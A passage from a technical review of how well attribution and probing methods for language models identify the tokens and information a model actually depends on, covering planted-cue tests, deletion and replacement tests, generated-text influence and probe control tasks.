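TDD converts vectors inside the model into next-token predictions and scores tokens by how they shift those predictions. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling sets of tokens. AtMan changes the attention to a token and measures the effect. AT2 is Cohen-Wang and colleagues' learned combination of attention heads, and attention bias optimization (ABO) is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

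The pattern was similar for two other models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, the gradient norm had hit ratios of 1.17% and 1.43%, compared with 0.72% and 0.82% for equal scores. ABO had about 15% on both models, so even the best method put most of its score on distractors. *AttnTrace* (2025), which traces outputs back to passages in long contexts, also describes gradients as noisy for this purpose.

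Much of the collapse that Zhang and colleagues report for existing methods in long prompts comes from how the hit ratio works. It is a share of the total score, and between 1,000 and 4,000 tokens the number of distractors rises from about 925 to 3,925. If each distractor keeps the same small score, their total roughly quadruples and the hit ratio falls. AT2's hit ratio fell by more than two-thirds, yet AT2 separated relevant tokens from distractors slightly better at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000. The gradient norm and input times gradient did get worse at separating them. By 4,000 tokens, input times gradient scored the average relevant token lower than the average distractor. Its scores can also be negative, which makes its hit ratio hard to interpret.

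### Spilled importance and missed tokens

The hit ratio measures how much importance a method assigns to distractors, not how many relevant tokens it misses. Suppose a method gives "Yin" a score of 100, each of the 3,925 distractors a score of 1, and everything else 0. The hit ratio is 100 ÷ 4,025, or 2.5%, even though the password ranks first. A method that puts its whole score on the opening instruction to be a helpful chat bot has a hit ratio of 100%, even though it misses the password completely.

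This is why the results for the gradient norm are less contradictory than they look. If the cue in one of Bastings and colleagues' 20-token reviews has a gradient norm of 3 and the other 19 tokens each have a norm of 1, the precision is 1.00, but the cue has only 3 ÷ 22, or 14%, of the total score.

Using the hit ratio also means assuming that the distractors have no effect on the output, but a model might respond to them even though they are irrelevant to the question. Zhang and colleagues found that methods often gave high scores to common function words, punctuation and breaks between sentences, which they treat as errors. Some of these tokens may act as attention sinks, and removing a sink can change how much a head takes from other tokens. The most common sink, however, is the first token of the prompt, which is part of the instructions, so any score it gets counts as a hit. Thousands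 of distractors could also have tiny effects that add up to a substantial total. Replacing the island story with another text and measuring the probability of "Yin" would test the assumption directly.

### Attention bias optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their method after an experiment with three contradictory passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model favoured "Yin". When they added a growing bias to the attention scores of the second message, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, while that of "Yin" fell until "Vin" became the more likely answer.

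ABO applies this kind of bias to every token at once and searches for the values that make the model's actual output most likely:

> minimize −log p(output | prompt, α) + λ Σ_i σ(α_i)

Here α_i is added to the attention scores of token i in every head and layer. The function σ maps each bias to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large biases, so that only tokens that help the output keep large biases. The final bias is the token's score. The search takes 50 to 200 steps, each requiring a gradient calculation, so ABO is much slower than computing a gradient norm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its results vary between runs. They average over three runs but don't report error bars.

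ABO is based on the idea that if extra attention to a token makes an output more likely, the token matters to that output. The password experiment doesn't establish this. Without the bias, the model answered "Yin", and adding the bias showed only that the second message *could* control the answer.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues chose 50 problems that models had misread, picked the neglected words by hand, and corrected 45 of the answers by adding a positive attention bias to those words. In one maths problem, 20% of a class of 20 students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A model took 25% of all 20 students and answered that 55% take hip-hop. With a positive bias on "remaining", it gave the correct answer, 60%. The words that responded to extra attention were therefore the ones the model had not used properly. ABO partly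 avoids this problem because it optimizes for the answer the model gave, and attention to a neglected word would often favour a different answer. But a high ABO score can still mean that a token would have supported the answer if the model had attended to it more.

### Removing the tokens with the lowest scores

A pruning experiment in the same paper says more about coverage, although it has no planted cue. Zhang and colleagues used questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They removed tokens from each prompt, starting with the lowest scores, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. A method that gives a needed token a low score loses it early. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-8B:

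| Ranking method | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed | 97% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 48.0% | 39.5% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 58.6% | 56.9% | 35.4% | 8.9% | 3.2% |
| Input × gradient | 58.4% | 56.7% | 36.0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| AT2 | 59.4% | 58.9% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 7.8% |
| ABO | 59.3% | 59.0% | 52.6% | 40.3% | 9.9% |

The gradient norm does far better here than expected from its hit ratios. The lower half of its ranking contained few tokens that the model needed, since accuracy was less than 2 percentage points lower after removing that whole half than after removing only the lowest tenth. But when only the top 5% of tokens remained, accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 40.3% for ABO. The gradient norm had therefore ranked many needed tokens in the upper half but below the top 5%, so an auditor who reads only the few most highlighted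 words would miss them.

The figures for heavy pruning should be read with some caution. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as multiple choice, yet accuracy under equal scores fell to zero, which is worse than guessing. The prompts had probably become too broken for the model to answer. If so, a ranking can do well partly by keeping the question and enough grammar to understand it. The experiment also tests whether the remaining tokens are sufficient, so it can miss dependence on a token whose replacement would have changed the answer.

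### Finding all the planted evidence

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage more directly, by recording how much of the known evidence appeared among the tokens each method ranked highest, such as the top 10%. Some tasks hide several facts among distractors and ask the model for two, four or eight of them. Others spread a chain of variable assignments through a text, where each value depends on an earlier one. Most examples come from tests that Pan and colleagues released with FlashTrace, a method that traces attribution back through a model's written reasoning.

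DeltaTrace, their own method, runs the model twice, once on the prompt and once with the tokens under study masked. It then works backwards like a gradient calculation, but replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs. For min(x, 1), the average slope between x = 0 and x = 2 is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change in x, which is 2, gives a score of 1, so the input gets credit even though the function is flat at x = 2. The scores add up to the change in the answer's log-probability between the two runs. But like integrated gradients, DeltaTrace gives two occurrences of "not" a score of 0 each when their effects cancel out.

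The next table gives recall on Qwen3-8B. Perturbation changes the input and measures the effect. Information Flow Routes traces the most influential connections through the network, and AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation for transformers.

| Task | Budget | Perturbation | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of 2 keys | 10% | 39.1% | 47.1% | 21.5% | 46.3% | 67.2% |
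| Values of 8 keys | 10% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| 2 values of one key | 10% | 25.5% | 57.5% | 25.4% | 53.5% | 77.8% |
| 8 values of one key | 10% | 8.0% | 17.9% | 15.9% | 19.5% | 25.2% |
| Variable chain, 2 steps | 10% | 26.7% | 81.2% | 83.4% | 72.4% | 93.8% |
| Variable chain, 10 steps | 30% | 40.7% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 83.4% | 90.5% |
| HotpotQA, all supporting facts | 30% | 35.4% | 85.4% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 85.4% |

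Coverage fell sharply when the answer drew on more facts. With eight keys, every method except DeltaTrace found less of the evidence than a random 10% of the tokens would contain, which is about 10% on average. Part of the fall may come from the 10% limit on selected tokens, because eight sentences take up more of it than two.

AttnLRP is the closest method in this comparison to an ordinary gradient, since it amounts to multiplying the input by a modified gradient. It missed about three-quarters of the evidence in the two-fact tasks but found most of the evidence in the variable chains. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it scored highest, though it beat DeltaTrace by only one question out of 48. Plain gradients can also succeed on recent models. In a test where the important tokens were not known in advance, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) masked the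 tokens that the gradient ranked highest and changed the model's wrong prediction in 58 of 60 cases.

Perturbation, the method closest to behavioural testing, did badly on almost every task. This may be due more to the experimental set-up than to the method itself. Liang and colleagues altered the prompt but kept the model's written response fixed. If the response has already stated a fact, the model can copy it from there, so removing the fact from the prompt may have little effect on the response tokens that follow.

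Recall also depends on what counts as evidence. In the tasks with hidden facts, the whole inserted sentence counts, but the model may not need every word of it. In Zhang and colleagues' password sentence, for example, the model probably doesn't need "to get into the". A method that correctly gave those words a low score would have lower recall. Low recall therefore overstates how much dependence the method missed, unless the tester also checks which parts of the inserted sentence matter.

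That problem is greater when labels identify the evidence than when researchers plant it. In the test set for *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, automatic annotation marks the tokens in stories and science passages that support an answer. Those tokens should matter, but a model might not have used them.

*Tokengeist* (2026) shows that agreement with labels can be misleading. It looks for the earlier turns of a conversation that led to an AI agent's action, and scores methods against labels from other language models. On one dataset, average attention and AT2 found only 18% of the source turns when they traced the action back in a single step. Tracing each intermediate turn back through its own context raised this to 87%. But the same procedure also improved a method that compared only the meaning of the texts, without using the model's internals, from 39.8% to 76.5%. Most of the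 labelled turns could therefore be found without information about how the model worked.

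## Tests that delete or replace tokens in ordinary text

Ordinary text has no planted cue, so researchers can't check an explanation against a known answer. They can still delete or replace tokens and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Many papers do this with two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues made standard in 2020 with the ERASER benchmark.

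### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency is how much of a prediction survives when the model sees only the highlighted tokens. Comprehensiveness is how much of it disappears when the model sees everything else. Both compare the probability of the predicted label y before and after the change:

> sufficiency drop = p(y given the full text) − p(y given only the highlighted tokens)
>
> comprehensiveness drop = p(y given the full text) − p(y given the text without them)

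A good explanation has a small sufficiency drop and a large comprehensiveness drop.

*ICE* uses the example "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels positive with a probability of 0.78. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Keeping only those two words gives a probability of 0.72, a sufficiency drop of 0.06. Suppose that deleting them instead, which leaves "a witty movie", gives 0.70, a comprehensiveness drop of only 0.08. The explanation is sufficient, but it omits "witty", which supports the prediction almost as well on its own.

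Comprehensiveness is therefore a more direct test of whether an explanation includes all the tokens the model depends on, but a good score doesn't guarantee that it does. Suppose a model labels "not good" as negative with a probability of 0.90, and the explanation highlights only "good". Deleting "good" might lower the probability to 0.50, the same as for an empty text. If no deletion can lower it further, the explanation gets the highest possible comprehensiveness score despite omitting "not". The sufficiency test would reveal the omission, because the model would label "good" alone as positive.

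Neither test swaps one word for another, so an explanation of the legal advice could pass both tests and still omit "Jamal", even if a different name would change the advice.

### The problem of broken sentences

Deletion often produces out-of-distribution inputs, such as "Gorgeous seductive", which are unlike the text the model learned from. The output may then change because the text is broken rather than because an important word is missing. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection for image classifiers in 2019, and Hase, Xie and Bansal examined it for language models in 2021. If almost any deletion lowers the probability of the label, explanations tend to look more comprehensive and less sufficient than they are.

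Hooker and colleagues also removed the highlighted parts from the training data and trained a new model on it, so that the model would be used to the gaps. But the new model might learn to rely on "witty" once "gorgeous" and "seductive" are gone, even if the original ignored it. F-Fidelity, a framework from 2025, fine-tunes the existing model on altered inputs instead. *ICE* objects that this shows how the model would behave if it understood altered inputs, while an auditor needs to know how the model in use behaves. The objection doesn't apply to a model like Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, whose original training already included masked words.

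Another remedy is to replace words with ones that fit the context, as Harbecke and Alt did with suggestions from BERT. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take the replacements from the model under study and average over its whole vocabulary:

> score of token i = log [ p(answer given the prompt) ÷ Σ_w p(w at position i given the other tokens) × p(answer given the prompt with w at position i) ]

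Suppose the model gives only three names a nonzero probability in the legal prompt: "Jamal" (0.5), "Connor" (0.3) and "Greg" (0.2). If its probability of answering "No" is 0.60, 0.50 and 0.10 with these names, the weighted average is 0.47, and the score of "Jamal" is log(0.60 ÷ 0.47), or 0.24.

A left-to-right model doesn't directly give the probability of a word given the text on both sides of it. Shilpika and colleagues derive it with Bayes' rule, by combining how likely each candidate is after the earlier text with how likely the later text is after that candidate. The method needs only output probabilities, but a full calculation must consider every token in the vocabulary at every position. Averaging over replacements can also hide dependence. If "Connor" gave 0.90 and "Greg" 0.15, the average would be 0.60 and "Jamal" would score 0, although either replacement changes the output considerably.

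### Comparing explanations with random tokens

*ICE* leaves the model unchanged and compares each explanation with random sets of tokens of the same size. If deletion damages the text in both cases, an explanation should still preserve more of the prediction than random tokens do. The test keeps the top 20% of tokens, deletes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the prediction remains:

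> share kept = (score with the highlighted tokens − score with empty text) ÷ (score with the full text − score with empty text)

In the film example, the score with empty text is 0.50, so the share kept is (0.72 − 0.50) ÷ (0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. *ICE* repeats this with 50 random sets. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the explanation beats, and an uninformative explanation should win about half the time. Here the explanation beats 46 of the 50, a win rate of 92%. The paper's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) ÷ 51, or 0.098, so even this result is not conclusive for a single sentence.

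*ICE* tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 texts per task. The tasks were classifying short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB) and news topics (AG News), and judging how two sentences relate (e-SNLI), for example whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The attribution scores came from gradients or from attention averaged over all heads and layers. The replacement tokens came from other texts in the same dataset, after a filter had removed some words that give away a label. Each cell below gives attention's win rate in percent under deletion, then under replacement.

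| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
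| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

The largest change is for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where attention's win rate falls from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with replacement. The gradient's win rate barely changes, from 83.7% to 83.4%. The two methods therefore look about equally good on this task if only deletion is tested, but attention looks worse than random if only replacement is tested.

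This case is unusual, however. The median difference between the two tests across the table is about 3 percentage points. In 23 of 28 cases, both win rates fall on the same side of 55%, the threshold *ICE* uses for positive evidence, so the choice of test usually doesn't change the conclusion about an explanation. The larger differences also vary in direction. On long reviews, both Llama models have much higher win rates under replacement, which *ICE* attributes to the damage from deleting most of a long text.

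Replacement doesn't produce natural text either. In the film example, it turns the review into "gorgeous a seductive an". Words from other texts can also be evidence for a different label. *ICE* found this in 3.7% of 490 texts, with no significant effect on win rates. Masking, which fills the gaps with a placeholder for unknown words, was much worse than either method. In a small test on GPT-2 with 100 short reviews, attention's win rate was 59.8% under deletion and 12.9% under masking.

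### Explanations that do worse than random

Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method won less than half the time, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. *ICE* calls all 18 "anti-faithful", but nine are within 5 points of 50%. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for a few other results, and these extend up to 5.5 points either way, so many of the nine may be no different from random. Only two combinations are below 40%, which the paper's colour scale marks as strongly anti-faithful. Both use the gradient, which won 39.1% of the time for DeepSeek on news topics and 29.5% for GPT-2 on e-SNLI.

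The GPT-2 result also depends on the prompt's wording. With three different prompts, the gradient's win rate on e-SNLI was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. GPT-2 was right only 31% to 34% of the time on this three-way task, no better than guessing, so its result is a poor guide to how gradients perform on a capable model.

For Llama 3.1, the gradient's top choice in the review "gorgeous, witty, seductive" was the article "a", and it lost to every random set. *ICE* found the same 0% win rate in three similar reviews, under both deletion and replacement. Yet the gradient's best result, 97.2% under deletion, came from the same model on e-SNLI. A method that works on one task may therefore fail on another, even with the same model.

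The number of highlighted tokens also affects the result. On German text with GPT-2, attention's win rate rose from 47.2% when the test kept 10% of tokens to 66.6% when it kept half. If researchers report only one cut-off, readers can't tell whether the method ranks the most important tokens badly or just needs more tokens to do well.

Human judgement can't replace these tests, because it is a poor guide to whether an explanation will pass the sufficiency test. The e-SNLI dataset includes words that people marked as justifying each label. For GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, *ICE* measured how much these words overlapped with each explanation's highlighted tokens, and found almost no correlation between the overlap and the win rate (absolute value below 0.04). The samples were too small to rule out a correlation of around 0.1, but a strong relationship is very unlikely.

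All these token-level win rates measure sufficiency, so they are weak evidence of coverage. An explanation that highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" can beat all 50 random sets even if "witty" would have worked just as well. Beating random tokens is also a low standard for someone who needs to find every token that matters.

In a separate experiment, *ICE* tests comprehensiveness on sentences in a model's written reasoning rather than on tokens in the prompt. It compares raw ERASER-style scores with win rates in 120 tests covering ten models, six tasks and both measures. The raw score and the win rate led to different conclusions in 53 tests, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, the raw comprehensiveness score was 0.86, but the win rate was 20% because removing random sentences usually did as much damage or more. The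 number of disagreements depends on the cut-offs (0.5 for the raw score and 55% for the win rate), but a raw comprehensiveness score clearly needs to be compared with the effect of removing random sentences.

### Scores that rise with the number of words kept

Zhao and Shan proposed softer tests in 2024, partly to avoid the damage that outright deletion causes. Instead of keeping a fixed set of tokens, their test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the embedding to zero. It then measures the distance D between the model's next-token distributions before and after the change:

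> soft sufficiency = max(0, D_empty − D_kept) ÷ D_empty
>
> soft comprehensiveness = D_removed ÷ D_empty

D_empty is the distance when every embedding is zero. For D_removed, the test keeps each token with probability one minus its score, so a token with a score of 0.9 is kept 10% of the time. Because D covers the whole distribution, these measures can detect changes that the probability of one label would not show.

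*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that methods can get better results simply by giving higher scores. If one method scores three tokens 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, the sufficiency test keeps 1.5 of them on average. If another method gives each token one-tenth of that score, the test keeps only 0.15. The first method preserves more of the prediction because the model receives more of the text.

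Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same average share of tokens. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, for example, gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.04, which keeps about one token on average instead of 1.5 and doesn't change how the tokens rank. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarize the results as the area under the curve.

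The table shows soft sufficiency on long film reviews. The uncorrected scores are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column gives the lower and higher of the corrected scores for Llama and Mistral 7B. Grad-ELLM is Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing zeroes a token's representation and measures the effect, and DeepLIFT traces the difference between an output and a reference output back to the inputs.

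| Method | Average words kept, uncorrected | Uncorrected score | Corrected scores, two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.481, 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.401, 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.463, 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.482, 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.479, 0.568 |
| Input × gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.484, 0.570 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.495, 0.603 |
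| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.526, 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second without the correction, ahead of every established method. The correction moved them to last place on both models, while attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom to the top two places. Any ranking from the original soft tests is therefore suspect unless the methods kept similar numbers of words.

The corrected comprehensiveness scores are less reassuring, because random scores came about sixth of nine methods on both models when averaged over five datasets. On one model, random scores beat every other method on short film reviews. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but on one of them its lead came entirely from a set of yes-or-no questions whose scores were several times as large as those on film reviews. Without that dataset, it would have come fourth. Huang and Chan also found that methods mostly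 beat random scores only when the target share was above 50%, so the tests give little support to the idea that a short list of top tokens contains what the model needs.

Equalizing the number of kept words also doesn't make the altered inputs natural. Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from the model's usual input.

### Influence that passes through the model's own words

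Deletion tests on classifiers usually measure one output. A chat model generates each token from the prompt and the answer so far, so a prompt word can affect the final advice indirectly, by changing an earlier sentence of the answer.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French. After the model has written "Le chien est", these words help it to predict that an adjective comes next. An attribution method can therefore correctly give them high scores for the next word, "noir", but a user who wants to know which English word produced "noir" is looking for "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt didn't matter.

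Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B as it answered 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier output received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt (the general instructions) 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, including the marker at the start of the text. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the split could be very different for long reasoning.

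The figures also depend on what the method explains. When Nguyen held the model's earlier output fixed and scored only the prompt, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original prompt scores, and a little under half of the top five tokens changed. Explaining the next token's probability instead of its raw score changed the ranking about as much. Nguyen therefore argues that researchers should state the score they explain, the output and generation process, what they hold fixed, and which tokens can receive attribution. A deletion test should then change only those tokens and measure the same score.

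In a matching test, the integrated gradients ranking beat random orderings for 91% of output tokens when Nguyen deleted the top tokens, and for 78% when he restored them to an otherwise blank input. It did so even though the scores often violated completeness, the requirement that they add up to the change in output. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice can change abruptly along the path from the baseline in ways the gradient doesn't capture. With 200 steps, the median discrepancy was still 47% of the change in output. The size of the discrepancy was only weakly related to how well the ranking did, so a failed completeness check doesn't show that a ranking is useless.

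Holding the earlier output fixed avoids crediting the model's own words, but it can hide the influence of a prompt token that shaped those words. Suppose the model answers the legal question in two sentences: "He may face bias in court. He should not plead guilty." The name might strongly affect the first sentence but have little direct effect on the second. If a tester deletes "Jamal" but leaves the first sentence in place, the probability of the second may barely change. Liang and colleagues' perturbation results probably had the same problem.

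Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace this indirect influence. Their method, CAGE, uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Here are invented shares for the legal answer:

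| Sentence explained | "Jamal" | "shoplifting" | First sentence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| He may face bias in court. | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| He should not plead guilty. | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Counting only direct influence on the final advice, "Jamal" scores 0.05 and "shoplifting" 0.15. CAGE passes the first sentence's share of 0.80 back to the prompt:

> total for "Jamal" = 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.53
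>
> total for "shoplifting" = 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.47

The name's score rises from a third of the score for "shoplifting" to slightly above it. For longer answers, CAGE adds up all the routes at once with the matrix formula A(I − A)⁻¹, where A contains the direct shares. The calculation resembles attention rollout, except that it follows influence through generated sentences instead of layers.

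Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on maths problems with the text "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the sentences of each problem. Their coverage score is the fraction of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. The table gives averages for two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Base method | Direct influence only | With CAGE |
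|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Replacing a sentence, change in whole distribution | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Replacing text with a language model's suggestions | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Replacing a sentence, change in the answer's probability | 0.23 | 0.43 |

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons. The gains were large for two of the replacement methods and small for the gradient-based ones. Even with CAGE, the average score stayed below 0.5, although the distractors were as easy to recognize as possible. But this score is stricter than recall. If four sentences matter and an explanation gives them 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the attribution, it identifies all four but scores only 0.75, because 40% is above the upper limit of 37.5%.

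Walker and Ewetz also replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons they report on this test, by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on two other tasks. This is stronger evidence than the coverage scores because it measures the model's response, but a prompt full of end-of-text tokens is another unnatural input.

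The shares behind each sentence in a CAGE graph must add up to 1, so the prompt always receives full credit for the answer, even if the model would have written much the same sentence for any prompt. The graph's totals are therefore not measured effects. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes words that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction rather than a direct account of the model's computation, and report that dropping either constraint made the explanations much less faithful.

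A tester can measure the indirect effect by changing the prompt and letting the model write a new answer. Nguyen points out that this measures something different from rescoring the original answer. It is the right test of whether Jamal would have received different advice under another name, because a new name can change the first sentence of the answer and, through it, the advice.

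## Experiments on probes: information that is present but not used

A probe can mislead an auditor about what the model depends on. It can detect information that the model never uses, or miss information that the model does use because the activation encodes it in a form the probe can't decode.

To see the first error, suppose the activation at the last position of the legal prompt has two entries. The first measures how weak the case is. The second is 1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The model calculates

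> score for "No" = 2 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

A man with a weak case might have the activation (3, 1), and a woman with the same case (3, −1). A probe that checks the sign of h₂ gets the defendant's sex right every time. But "No" scores 6 for both defendants, because the output weight on h₂ is zero.

For the second error, suppose men's activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on the offence, and women's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No linear probe can classify all four activations correctly, because no straight line separates the men's from the women's. But the model's next layer could easily calculate |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 for every man and 0 for every woman, and the model could base its advice on that value.

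### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can also learn a task by itself. In 2019, researchers often treated a probe's high accuracy as evidence that a model had learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by giving probes a task with no linguistic content. They assigned each distinct word a random tag from the 45 used for parts of speech, so that "cat" might have tag 12 wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

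> selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

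The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags, but much better at memorizing random ones. In a second task, a nonlinear probe had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, and it did slightly better on the meaningless version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to encode a property best. For parts of speech, the linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

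*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on a control task also depends on the activation being probed. The random tag is a function of the word, so it is easier to learn from an activation that clearly identifies the word. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers has the same ambiguity because, as they suggest, word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

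A simple probe reduces memorization but makes the second error more likely. *Pareto Probing* (2020) therefore argues for reporting accuracy and complexity together, since researchers can easily game either one alone.

Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing their position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the control. The average margin in AUROC, a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5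 7B.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, reasonably takes high selectivity to mean that the activation genuinely encodes the property. But high selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the property. In the first example above, a probe for the defendant's sex could be perfectly selective, and the advice would still not depend on h₂.

### Properties that were useless in training

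Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether models encode properties that can't help with their training task. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers selected about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They made two similar sets, one in which every subject was singular and one in which every object was. For comparison, they trained models on the same number of ordinary pairs.

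They then trained probes to recover each property from the models' sentence vectors. The table gives the probes' accuracy for a recurrent network that averages its word vectors; guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

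Much of this information came from word embeddings already trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two kinds of training data.

Another experiment used an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Half of the strings, chosen at random, had a "c" inserted that had no connection with the answer. Probes could still detect the "c" much more often than chance. Probe accuracy was lower for networks with smaller activation vectors, which suggests that models keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

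These results show that probe accuracy doesn't indicate whether a property was useful in training, at least for the recurrent and word-averaging models in the study. The models could still have depended on the tokens that mark tense. A model trained only on past-tense sentences hasn't learned how to treat the present tense, so its answers might change erratically when the tense changes. Ravichander and colleagues didn't test whether this happened in their models.

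### Amnesic probing

A direct test of use is to remove the property from the activation and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. The technique is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a single direction w, each step is

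> new h = h − (w · h ÷ ‖w‖²) w

In the first example, the probe's direction is (0, 1), so the activation (3, 1) becomes (3, 0). The score for "No" stays at 6, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use the defendant's sex.

Deleting directions can harm a model whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted an equal number of random directions. The table shows the effect on BERT's final layer, where each vector has 768 entries. With its vectors intact, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because its input included the word it had to predict.

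| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deleting the property | Words correct after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
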